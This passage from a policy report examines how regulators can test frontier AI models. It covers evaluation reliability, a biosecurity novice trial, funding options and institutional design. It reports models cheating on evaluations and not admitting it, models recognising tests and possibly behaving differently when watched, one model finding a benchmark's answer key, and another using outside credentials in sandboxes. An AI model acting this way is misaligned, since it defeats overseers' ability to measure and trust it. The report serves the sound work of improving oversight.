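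METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of others and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, but it based this partly on other test scores OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve the post. METR says it understood the review to cover only confidential information, and that the review changed none of its conclusions. It nevertheless warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

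If the law had set a limit of 40 hours, the scoring rule would have decided whether GPT-5.6 Sol was legal. METR's usual rule was in place before the test, which would have helped in a dispute, but the top of the interval it gives is exactly 40 hours. It would be better to repair the faulty tasks and test the model again, and a regulator has to allow time for this in its deadlines. The test did support a different finding, that the model often breaks rules. That could justify limits on how much freedom a company gives the model, although METR believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often it breaks them.

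Time horizons are imprecise even when nobody disputes the scoring. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Estimates with ranges this wide can show a trend over several years of models, but they are a poor basis for a legal distinction between two models released in the same month.

Like OpenAI's model, every model that AISI checked for this behaviour tried to cheat at least some of the time, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The rate did not rise or fall consistently with ability. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they did not reliably admit to what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either.

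AISI uses another model to search the records, and staff also read transcripts by hand before AISI publishes a capability result. They checked the automated search against cases that people had found, but AISI still treats the search's counts as a minimum. This work delays results, but a regulator that doesn't plan for it will publish scores it can't defend.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can also follow every rule and still give a misleading result if it behaves better because it has worked out that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can detect testing in *EvalDetectBench*, a paper with two co-authors from AISI. They gave 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers by the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so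 guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored highest in their family.

The researchers asked the models directly, so they measured the ability to spot a test, which a model may not use unless asked. Still, Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic looked inside a model and found signs that it recognised a test in about 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark, against less than 1% of real conversations. Models recognise tests more often than they say so in writing, so a regulator that only searches transcripts for remarks about testing will miss most cases.

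Researchers disagree about how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly, and another in which the same kind of edit had small effects at most. *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, reports mixed evidence. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. But the researchers found no systematic influence on outcomes, and in one case the model reasoned that the right answer might be to refuse, then carried out the instruction anyway. More blatant dangers may also look more like tests, so the model could be reacting to the danger rather than to its suspicion.

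If models behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, a model can meet a limit in testing and exceed it in practice. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the "evaluation differential" as the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in ordinary use. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the limit is 10%. If the differential is minus 20 percentage points, the model schemes in 25% of real cases. They also prove that an average score can't reveal the differential, however many runs it includes, because two models with the same average can have different differentials.

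This affects how to read figures such as Anthropic's 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, the share of sandbox scenarios in which the model used files or credentials from outside. With more than 1,800 scenarios, chance alone could shift that figure by less than one percentage point either way. That margin does not cover the possibility that the model, which often voiced suspicion of being tested, behaves differently in real use. Only a comparison with such use can reduce this uncertainty, which is a strong reason for a regulator to ask for companies' internal logs. Li and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish, next to each safety result, how easily models recognise the test. A regulator could adopt that rule at once, since Li and colleagues' software works with Inspect.

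### Leaks, faults and tests that wear out

Test questions can leak into a model's training data, but a model can now also find the answers during the test. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed which web-research benchmark it was facing, located the answer key and used it. The benchmark was public, and the model needed the internet to do the task. When a test requires internet access, a regulator needs private questions whose answers are not online.

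Faulty tasks can also make a model look less capable than it is. AISI once misconfigured a hacking task so that nobody could have solved it. It noticed the error because the model tried so persistently to get round the problem that it set off a security alert. A team that missed the error would have recorded the model's failure as a lack of skill. Someone should solve every task by the permitted route before a model attempts it.

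Other tests stop working because models get too good at them. When the AI Security Institute removed the limit of 2.5 million tokens from its short hacking tasks, the best models succeeded so often that the institute could no longer calculate a time horizon. The limit makes the models look weaker than they are, but the institute needs it to calculate that figure. Regulators will often face this trade-off between realistic and comparable tests, and they should run both.

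Even a sound result goes out of date, and how fast depends on what it found. AISI's early test of Mythos Preview, for instance, understated what a later version could do. But a model that has completed an attack once remains able to do so, and its successors probably will be too. A finding that a model lacks an ability should therefore name the exact version tested and expire when the company changes that version.

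### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the most careful public experiment on a frontier hazard, a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work related to making a virus. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone.

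For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions with no one to teach them. Their five tasks used harmless materials and stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered in advance that their main question was how many people in each group would complete the three central tasks. The people who judged the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

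Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks. The estimated ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled the tasks suggested that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through most of the intermediate steps.

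The uncertainty is so wide because almost everybody failed. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial needs about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, more than three times as many as this one had. The trial found no significant difference, but a regulator can't conclude from this that AI made no difference.

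Nine months later, researchers from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the participants' notebooks. In one task, people had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, entirely on a computer, and then assemble them by hand. The original coding counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them completed the whole task, so hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that many had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had started the hands-on stage with a combination and a method that could work. The success rate among those 29 was 41%, about twice what the original coding implied.

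Better models will help beginners only a little if beginners fail for lack of hands-on practice, but a lot if they fail because the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that the 2025 models made, but they concede that people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. On tasks done purely on a computer, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to a study cited in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

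Three organisations paid for the trial: the Frontier Model Forum (the AI companies' joint safety body), the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The first two each had a seat on an advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues consulted the funders on parts of the design but say the funders had no authority over it. Staff at six AI companies also helped with design and operations. A finding that AI gives little help suits those companies, as critics will point out. But the trial had good protections against bias. An independent statistician assigned people to groups, and the researchers fixed their analysis before they knew who was in which group and published the code.

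### Trials that outlast the models

The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to one of its researchers, writing for METR (2026). They had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval, recruit and train the participants, and then wait for cells to grow, which can't be sped up. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The researchers gave participants access to GPT-5 with 15 days left and Claude Opus 4.1 with four days left. The results appeared six months after the last session.

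No company will hold a model back for a year to wait for a trial, so requiring one before each release would in effect ban new models. The METR proposal is to run trials about every six months, alongside quick tests of each new model. For this to work, the regulator should also run the quick tests on the models used in the trial, so it can match scores to laboratory results. If a new model scores much higher than those models, a reassuring result from the last trial no longer applies to it. The weakness is that models already beat experts on most biology question sets, so their scores have little room left to rise.

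A regulator can partly get around this by saving the participants' conversations. It could put their questions to each new model within days, in the beginners' own vague wording, and have biologists grade the advice. This would show whether mistakes in the earlier advice persist, but not whether people would succeed with better advice.

The METR author adds that late testing is tolerable only if the company can still tighten safeguards after release. A company can do this with a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, so for open-weight models the regulator has to rely on the most recent trial and allow a wide margin for error.

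### The controls a regulator can afford

Held-out tests are tests that developers have never seen. For each hazard, a regulator should keep a private set of questions and a public set of similar difficulty. If a model does much better on the public set, it has probably seen the answers. Running the private questions on a company's servers may expose them, so the team has to keep writing new ones.

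A regulator needs **human baselines** to interpret test scores. In the biology trial, more than half the beginners without AI grew cells, far more than the researchers had expected. Had the researchers tested only people with AI, they might have credited the models with skills that participants got from YouTube, which both groups rated their most helpful resource. Baseline data is scarcest for the hardest tasks. AISI has only a few expert timings for its six longest hacking tasks, which largely determine its figures for the best models.

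**Repeated runs** reduce the effect of luck. If a model behaves well in every one of *n* independent runs, the true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A hundred clean runs are compatible with a rate of 3%, and it takes about 300 to rule out a rate above 1%. More runs of the same task don't show how the model would do on a different one, so the team also needs more tasks. AISI accounts for variation between both tasks and runs when it calculates its margins of error, by randomly resampling them 1,000 times.

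Joint tests between national institutes make a result harder to dismiss as one government's opinion. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. But agreement is weak evidence if both institutes relied on the same contractors, so they should test the same model on the same hazard question but each write their own tasks. If their verdicts differ, neither verdict is ready to be used in a restriction.

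Journal peer review is too slow, so a regulator could keep a small group of outside reviewers with security clearance, send them the plan before the test and the transcripts afterwards, and give them a week to respond. The reanalysis of the biology trial shows why they need the raw records. The error was in how the researchers had classified events, which no reader of the paper could have seen. Reviewers with no stake are hard to find in such a small field. Two of the four people who did the reanalysis had helped with the original study or commented on its manuscript.

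### What carries over from reactors

The NRC came to trust its computer codes by predicting an experiment, running it and correcting the code. AI regulators can follow the first two steps. Before they learned the result of the biology trial, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. They were wrong about both groups, and especially about the gap. Because they had given numbers, everyone could see how far the models' high scores on written tests had misled them. After respondents learned the result and one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved closer together, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They also predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a later trial found a fivefold effect. A regulator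 should collect estimates of how possible results would change the risk before a trial, because they help it choose the result that would trigger action.

Two other practices from nuclear regulation transfer easily to AI. Since 1988, reactor companies that use realistic calculations have had to estimate the uncertainty in them. A regulator could require AI developers to do the same for every score in a system card, and to state how they counted attempts that broke the test's rules. Foreign researchers could also re-examine data from the NRC's experiments years later, and AI test records should be preserved as carefully.

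The correction step is the only one that doesn't carry over from reactor codes to frontier AI. Engineers could repair a reactor code because they had a theory of how water and steam behave. No comparable theory connects a model's test scores to what a person can do with it, or its behavior in a sandbox to its behavior in an office. After the biology trial, researchers could attribute the failed forecast to participants' poor lab technique, their poor questions or the model's bad advice, but they had no equations for working out which. Each check's results therefore apply to the models, people and tasks it included and to little else, so a regulator will have to keep funding new checks.

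## Paying for the work

Because test results on frontier models go out of date, a regulator needs steady income more than one large grant. Governments spend about $10 million to $90 million a year on the bodies that test these models, which is little compared with the revenue of the companies being tested. Choosing where the money comes from is harder, because each source makes some research easier to fund and some more difficult.

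### What public bodies spend now

The AI Security Institute (AISI) puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. The government's June 2025 spending plans gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That money is part of a £2 billion AI programme that Highways Magazine says runs from 2026-27 to 2029-30, so it averages £60 million a year, roughly in line with AISI's figure.

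In the Budget of 28 October 2026 the government added £120 million to AISI's funding. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not give the number of years this covers, although it gives three years for £23 million awarded to the AI Economics Institute. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set departments' day-to-day budgets only up to 2028-29 and their capital budgets up to 2029-30. If AISI spends the new money over two years, it will have about £126 million a year in total, and if over three, about £106 million.

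The table shows each body's spending per year, with pounds converted to dollars at the rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (£120 million to $161 million).

| Body | Yearly amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| AISI before the 2026 Budget | £66 million ($89 million) | The institute's own funding; it lists its priority access to public supercomputers separately |
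| AISI after the Budget | £106–126 million ($142–169 million) | Assumes the extra £120 million lasts two or three years |
| CAISSI | $10 million | The whole unit |
| EU AI Office, testing contracts only | About €3 million | The €9.08 million tender, assuming that all six lots last three years, as the weapons contract does |
| NRC research office, fiscal year 2021 | $81 million | $42 million for outside research and travel, and $39 million for salaries |

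The EU figure greatly understates the AI Office's technical work, because the European Commission pays the office's staff and the Joint Research Centre separately. The NRC figure is in 2021 dollars and leaves out a $16 million university programme. Even so, AISI before the Budget and the NRC's research office were of similar size, and the research office accounted for a little over 9% of the NRC's budget request that year. The Associated Press puts CAISSI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's.

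AISI will also have to compete for specialists with new public bodies. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), the same Budget gave £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents.

### General taxation

Taxes pay for both AISI and CAISI. A tax-funded body can publish a finding that costs a developer a great deal of money without reducing its own budget for the next year. It can also study harms to people who aren't customers of any developer, and open-weight models whose makers might never pay a fee.

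A government research institute's budget depends on how much the government of the day cares about the subject. CAISI gets $10 million from a government that would prefer companies to police themselves. In Britain, where interest is high, the parliamentary secretary Ruth Anderson said that AISI would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly. The move probably protects AISI's funding under Andy Burnham, but a prime minister with other priorities could cut it just as easily.

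Companies often want taxpayers to spend more on testing. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money. The British technology trade body techUK asked for more AISI funding before the Budget, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) called the £120 million "a welcome win". The companies may sincerely want competent testers, but they also get free testing and can name a government body in their system cards.

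A fixed grant doesn't grow with demand, either. In late November Burnham opened AISI's expertise to other countries and offered AI companies its help with independent evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street. Unless AISI's money and staff grow too, each evaluation it does for another government will take time from its own research. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Britain would have to "retain, resource and constantly refresh" its capabilities at the frontier.

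### How the NRC charges the companies it regulates

The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to recover about 100% of its budget from its licensees, apart from a list of exempt activities. For fiscal year 2026 the agency had $971.5 million, of which fees covered $818.9 million and taxpayers the remaining $152.6 million, according to the NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*.

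Congress sets the NRC's total budget each year. The NRC subtracts the cost of exempt activities and charges licensees for the rest. It bills each company by the hour for work on that company's applications and inspections, and recovers costs it can't attribute to one company through annual fees. Licensees include the owners of power reactors, fuel factories and stores of spent fuel, and organisations that use radioactive material in medicine and industry. Reactor owners probably pay the most, since operating reactors account for 63% of the programme spending that the NRC requested for 2027. No company can stop a research project by refusing to pay, because Congress and the Commission decide the spending before the NRC bills anyone.

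Most of the exempt activities benefit the public at large or companies that don't yet hold a licence. They include general work on homeland security, some oversight of waste at defence sites, audits of a separate defence nuclear safety board and the preparation of rules for advanced reactors. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 added international work on nuclear exports and innovation, and work on advanced reactors at Department of Energy or critical national security sites. It also exempted part of the overheads of reviewing advanced reactor applications.

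The NRC funds research on the safety of existing reactors through the annual fees it charges their owners. When it studies fires in power plants, every owner shares the cost, including those who think their plants are already safe enough. Owners gain when research leads the NRC to relax a rule, as the LOFT experiments eventually did. When research leads it to tighten one, they pay for both the research and the modifications to their plants. Research on a hazard that nobody has yet seen offers them nothing in the year they pay for it, so they have good reason to press Congress and the Commission not to fund it.

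The fee base can shrink as well. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2021* (2020) lists the expected closure of one power plant, Duane Arnold, among the reasons for needing less money. The agency's budget had fallen by 17% since 2014, excluding two programmes treated separately, and its staff by 25%. For 2027 the NRC asked for 8.3% less for reactor safety, partly because it planned less reactor research, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed FY 2027 DOE, NRC budgets ask for less*.

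Research that is exempt from fees and paid for by taxpayers can still be cut. The work on rules for advanced reactors is exempt, but the NRC's 2027 request would cut it by 24%, from $19.4 million to $14.7 million, while the agency's whole budget would fall by 8.1%. The university research programme was also exempt in 2021. The NRC requested no money for it that year, down from $16 million, but the research office's plan still shows $16 million, so Congress apparently restored the money. The 2027 request would again cut the programme to nothing, from $12.4 million. Research on future reactors is therefore exposed to White House budget cuts, while research on existing reactors is exposed to objections from the licensees who pay for it.

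Fees explain only part of the decline in NRC research. Outside research spending fell by about half between 1981 and 1986, before Congress first required near-total fee recovery in 1990. A strong argument for the fee system is that the companies that create a risk should pay to control it. A regulator funded by fees also doesn't compete with hospitals for money.

These weaknesses would be worse in AI. A handful of companies would pay nearly everything, so each would notice its share of every project and could complain directly to ministers. Hourly billing would also steer the regulator towards confirmatory research, because it can bill a developer for testing that developer's model but has no obvious customer to bill for a study of how to oversee models whose written reasoning people can no longer trust.

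### A levy on revenue or compute

A levy avoids billing for particular pieces of work by charging every large developer the same small percentage. In August 2026 The Business Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion, and Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion. A levy of 0.1% on both would raise:

0.001 × ($40 billion + $65 billion) = $105 million a year

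That would pay for all of AISI before the Budget, with $16 million left over. If the companies passed the whole cost on, a $20 monthly subscription would rise by two cents.

The revenue figures come from unaudited press reports, and annualised revenue is a projection, usually the latest month multiplied by twelve. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in late September that OpenAI's annualised revenue was near $70 billion, which would raise the levy's yield to $135 million. A real levy would use the previous year's audited accounts, and it would raise less than $105 million at first because both companies have been growing fast.

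The calculation also assumes that one authority can charge for sales everywhere, but a British regulator could reasonably charge only for British sales. If those were 5% of the total, which is a guess, the same levy would raise about $5 million. Raising AISI's $89 million from British sales would take a rate of about 1.7%, which the companies would fight much harder. The United States and the European Union have large enough markets to run their own levies, while smaller countries would do better to share one.

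AI revenue is harder to define for some developers than for others. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, but Google puts its models into products that earn money from advertising. A developer of open-weight models may earn almost nothing from a model that many thousands of people download and nobody can withdraw. A levy on revenue would therefore collect the least from the developers of some of the models that a regulator most needs to study.

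A levy on compute would cover those models and the ones a company uses only internally. Running the two million GPUs planned for OpenAI's Stargate project for a year would use about 17.5 billion GPU-hours, so a charge of 0.6 cents per GPU-hour would raise $105 million from that project. But the regulator would need inspectors or reports from data centre owners to check the bills. Chips also differ in speed, so GPU-hours are an uneven measure of compute. Companies could avoid the levy by building their next data centre in a country without one, which would be a particular problem for Britain because it is trying to attract data centres.

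Both kinds of levy tie the regulator's budget to the industry's success. The money grows when companies are racing to release models, which is when a regulator needs it, but falls in a slump, when companies may spend less on safeguards. A regulator funded by the levy also has a financial reason to avoid measures that slow the industry down, even if its staff never think of it that way. The simplest protection is to pay the levy into the general treasury and have the legislature set the regulator's budget several years ahead, so that neither a bad year for sales nor a restriction on a popular model reduces it.

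### Credits instead of cash

The British government's planned AI Biosecurity Lab is the clearest case of companies giving a public body their products rather than money. The government will put in £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for their models, nominally up to two-thirds of the lab's resources. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI* reported the offer as £200 million "from OpenAI and Anthropic", which sounds like cash. But the credits are valued at the companies' list prices and cost the companies only what it takes to run the models.

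HM Treasury says the lab will use AI to detect and monitor biological threats. The lab will also work with Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that applies AI to the life sciences. A further £65 million, outside the lab's budget, will strengthen biological surveillance and pay for countermeasures against priority diseases. TechRadar noted that the government had published few details of the lab by the time of the Budget. According to TVN24's *Pierwsza taka instytucja na świecie. Wielka Brytania przeznaczy miliony*, nobody had said on what terms the companies would provide the credits.

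There is a good case for accepting the credits. The lab's job is defensive and it has no authority over the companies, so it isn't judging its donors. It needs capable models, and without the credits it would have to buy them from the same companies with money that could pay for biologists and laboratory equipment. The companies also have a duty to help, since their models add to the threat. techUK describes the offer as credits "and access", which may mean the lab gets models or versions that ordinary customers can't use.

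The amount, worth about $268 million, is also far more than any testing programme would need. It would pay for some 1,400 of the large test campaigns priced at $190,000 each, so the lab presumably expects to run models on a large scale for its own research.

The first objection is that researchers can spend credits only with the companies that issued them. If Claude and GPT are free and every other model costs money, researchers will build their software and methods around Claude and GPT, and the lab will find it expensive to switch when the credits run out. It will also have less reason to compare these models with Google's or with open-weight ones.

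Credits also leave the donors in control of supply. A company can retire a model halfway through a study, change its prices or let the credits expire. AISI learned in September 2026 that access to American models can stop for reasons unrelated to the researchers. The lab may need the companies' permission even for routine work, because its staff will have to ask questions about dangerous biology every day and the companies' safeguards block some of them. Unless the terms prevent it, the companies could also read the lab's questions and learn which diseases worry the British government.

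The most serious worry is that the lab won't ask some questions. If its researchers suspected that the donors' newest models were making attacks easier, they would be well placed to find out, but the study might annoy the companies that supply most of their resources. They might leave it to AISI even if nobody pressured them. When the package came out, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it would be "totally inappropriate" to hand the technology to "tech barons" and let them "rip". That is a reason to publish the terms of the gift before the lab opens.

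The case against accepting credits is much stronger for a regulator than for a laboratory like this one, because the regulator would be using them to judge the donor. A regulator should pay the ordinary price for every test that could lead to a restriction. If it accepts credits for other work, the donor should have no right to withdraw them, they should last at least as long as the project, and the regulator should keep enough cash to repeat any important result on another company's model. Capping credits at perhaps a fifth of the regulator's spending on models would also help.

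Private investment creates a milder version of the same problem. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend, offers grants of up to £1 million alongside venture capital for commercial products. Investors back work that somebody can sell, so research that leads to no product has to rely on the grants.

### A budget for three sizes of body

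The three budgets below match the levels of capacity described at the start: a critical reader of companies' evidence, a confirmatory tester that repeats their tests, and a producer of new science that designs its own. They use the following unit costs, most of which are assumptions. A regulator with real quotations should use those instead.

| Item | Figure used | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
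| One member of staff | $200,000 a year | Middle of AISI's pay range for its red team, plus 40% for employment costs. The 40% is an assumption, as is using one rate for all staff |
| Frontier models tested | 12 a year | Assumption |
| Test campaign per model | $4,000, $190,000 or $640,000 | The modest and large campaigns priced earlier, and the large one with attempts of a billion tokens |
| Elicitation and repeated tests | Triple the cost of each campaign | Assumption |
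| Own compute | $3 per GPU-hour | Assumption |
| Small exercise with experts | $500,000 | Assumption |
| Laboratory trial with 500 novices | $6.2 million | Scaled up from the $1.9 million trial with 153 people, assuming that costs rise in proportion |
| Secure premises | $30,000 per member of staff a year, on top of ordinary office costs | Assumption |
| Research project commissioned outside | $268,000 | The £200,000 limit on grants from AISI's Challenge Fund, assuming that every project costs the maximum |

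The pay range of £65,000 to £145,000 comes from AISI's advert *Expression of Interest- Red Team*, and the grant limit comes from Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

The staff and project numbers are also assumptions. The critical reader has 15 staff, runs a small set of hacking tests on each model to see whether the company's claims are plausible, and commissions five projects a year. The tester has 100 staff, half of them technical, as at AISI. It runs a large campaign on every model, uses 460,000 GPU-hours for fine-tuning, repeats two company exercises with experts and commissions ten projects. The producer has 200 staff and runs the billion-token version of each campaign. It uses about 2 million GPU-hours for fine-tuning, interpretability research and training one model well below the frontier. It runs a laboratory trial every six months and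 commissions 20 projects.

| Yearly cost in millions of dollars | Critical reader | Confirmatory tester | Producer of new science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| Model use | 0.1 | 6.8 | 23.0 |
| Own compute | 0 | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| Human studies | 0 | 1.0 | 12.4 |
| Secure premises | 0.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Commissioned research | 1.3 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| **Total** | **4.9** | **34.9** | **92.9** |

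CAISSI's $10 million would pay for two critical readers but less than a third of a tester. The producer costs about as much as AISI did before the Budget, but this is only mild reassurance that the figures are about right, because the estimates use AISI's staff numbers and pay. The levy calculated above would cover any one of the three.

Pay is the largest cost in every column. If the producer had to double pay to keep its 100 technical staff, its budget would rise by $20 million, to about $113 million. That is still tiny by the industry's standards, which suggests that civil service pay rules limit a regulator's quality more than its total budget does.

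The estimate for model use is the most likely to be wrong. A regulator that covers every new model might face 24 releases a year rather than 12, and the producer would then need another $23 million. Longer tasks would also raise the cost, while falling token prices would lower it. A regulator should therefore hold part of its model budget in reserve and decide in advance which tests to drop first if money runs short.

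A cautious finance ministry will look for savings in the human studies, since two trials a year cost $12.4 million and may find nothing. Running one a year would halve the cost, but the latest trial would then often be two or three model generations out of date. Smaller trials would be a false economy, because the 2025 trial was already too small to give a clear answer.

### Which money for which work

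The regulator should charge developers for the tests it repeats on every new model, because each release adds a cost it can measure. In the tester's budget, model use comes to about $570,000 per model. A flat charge of that size would be small for OpenAI or Anthropic but could keep a small developer out of the market, so the regulator should waive it for developers below a certain revenue. It also has to define "new model" carefully, or companies will call each one an update to avoid the charge.

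Anticipatory research should not depend on charges for particular models. Taxes or a levy could pay for it, if the legislature sets the amount for at least three years at a time and the regulator doesn't have to defend each project to the companies. The NRC's experience suggests that the law should set a minimum share for this research, since both licensees and the White House have found the work easy to cut. A fifth of staff time, the share proposed earlier for questions not tied to an immediate decision, would cost $4 million a year in salaries for the tester and $8 million for the producer.

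## Deciding who controls the researchers and what they publish

A budget fixed for several years protects researchers from a bad year for the industry, but not from a superior who dislikes their results. In 2026 CAISI, the American testing unit, lost two directors, stopped publishing its reports and came under closer White House supervision. No law prevented this. How easily it can happen depends partly on where in government the researchers work.

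### Inside the regulator, beside it or in a ministry

The NRC keeps its researchers inside the agency that licenses reactors. This lets them use the agency's power to obtain data and work near the people who should use their results. But working nearby doesn't ensure cooperation, since the 1986 review found that the research and licensing offices cooperated mostly on paper. A regulator also has little reason to study its own mistakes. If its researchers suspect that a test missed a danger in an AI model it has already cleared, the officials who cleared the model may be the ones who would have to approve a follow-up study.

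A separate research body could do that study without their approval. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States, often criticises the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates the airlines. The board can't order an airline to do anything, but the transport secretary has to answer its recommendations within 90 days. Separation is harder in a field with few specialists, though, because the regulator and the research body would compete for the same people. If the regulator left all the testing to the other body, it might lose the ability to judge the results.

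Britain put its researchers in a ministry and has no frontier AI regulator. The best argument for this is that companies share more with a body that cannot punish them. A developer that shows AISI a flaw in its safeguards gets expert help fixing it, but showing the same flaw to the EU's AI Office might give the office evidence for a case that could cost the developer 3% of its turnover. The record so far fits this argument, though the comparison is weak because the AI Office has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026. AISI's staff have attacked companies' internal monitoring systems at the companies' invitation, while the AI Office, which can legally demand far more, has only sent questions. In aviation, where the record is longer, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots since the 1970s, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally agrees not to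 use them to punish the people who file them.

Companies or their governments can withdraw voluntary access, as AISI learned when the White House asked American developers to hold back new models. Companies' frankness is also less useful when nobody can act on it. If a company told AISI about a serious danger and decided to release the model anyway, AISI could only inform ministers, who have no law written for such cases.

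Setting up a regulator beside AISI would not automatically preserve this frankness. If the regulator could read all of AISI's files, companies would treat AISI as its agent and tell it less. But without any access, the regulator might approve a model that AISI knew was dangerous. A compromise based on the aviation rule would let the regulator use information that a company volunteered to AISI to restrict a dangerous model, but not to fine the company unless it had lied or hidden an incident. Developers might still share less than they do now, because a delayed release can cost them more than a fine.

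Wherever the researchers work, they should not also have to promote an industry. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help British firms that test AI systems become trusted suppliers. The government thinks this market could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee sees AI testing as a possible British export. If AISI had to judge the work of firms it had helped to build, it would face a milder version of the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the separate UK Accreditation Service certify the firms against requirements that AISI helps to write. That removes part of the problem, but AISI would still have an interest in the industry's success.

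### What the Commons committee proposed

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began taking evidence on 13 October 2026. It heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to current staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). AISI appeared last, alongside senior officials. The committee published its report on 18 November and calls it the first of a series.

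The report identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Several concern evidence, including the lack of a statutory power to access models, independent checks on companies' safety claims and compulsory incident reporting. The committee calls AISI's work "invaluable" but stresses that the institute is not a regulator. It warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public and company assessments of a model disagree.

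The committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new statutory regulator, separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator could require independent verification of safety claims, pause risky training and testing, delay or ban a model's release, and suspend a service whose risks the company cannot control. Developers of high-risk systems would have to back up their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

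Under this plan, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. AISI would supply the technical evidence and the regulator would enforce the limits. The committee had heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them, as Anthropic did with CB-2. Letting ministers set the thresholds would also spare researchers from defending a political choice as if it were a scientific one.

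Ministers could still abuse this arrangement by waiting for the result and then moving the limit. The law should therefore require them to publish each limit before AISI runs the test, and to explain any later change to Parliament. It should also set out how a company can challenge the evidence, because the committee thinks firms, the public and Parliament are entitled to know this.

A regulator separate from AISI would need the power to make AISI study its questions. Otherwise the institute might put the regulator's requests behind the prime minister's. Congress solved the same problem for the NRC in 1974 by requiring other federal agencies to do the research that the NRC requests and pays for. A British bill could give the regulator that right over AISI, and a budget to pay for the work. The regulator would also need its own specialists to frame the questions and interpret the answers.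 This would probably take a team at least as large as the 15-person "critical reader" costed earlier at about $5 million a year.

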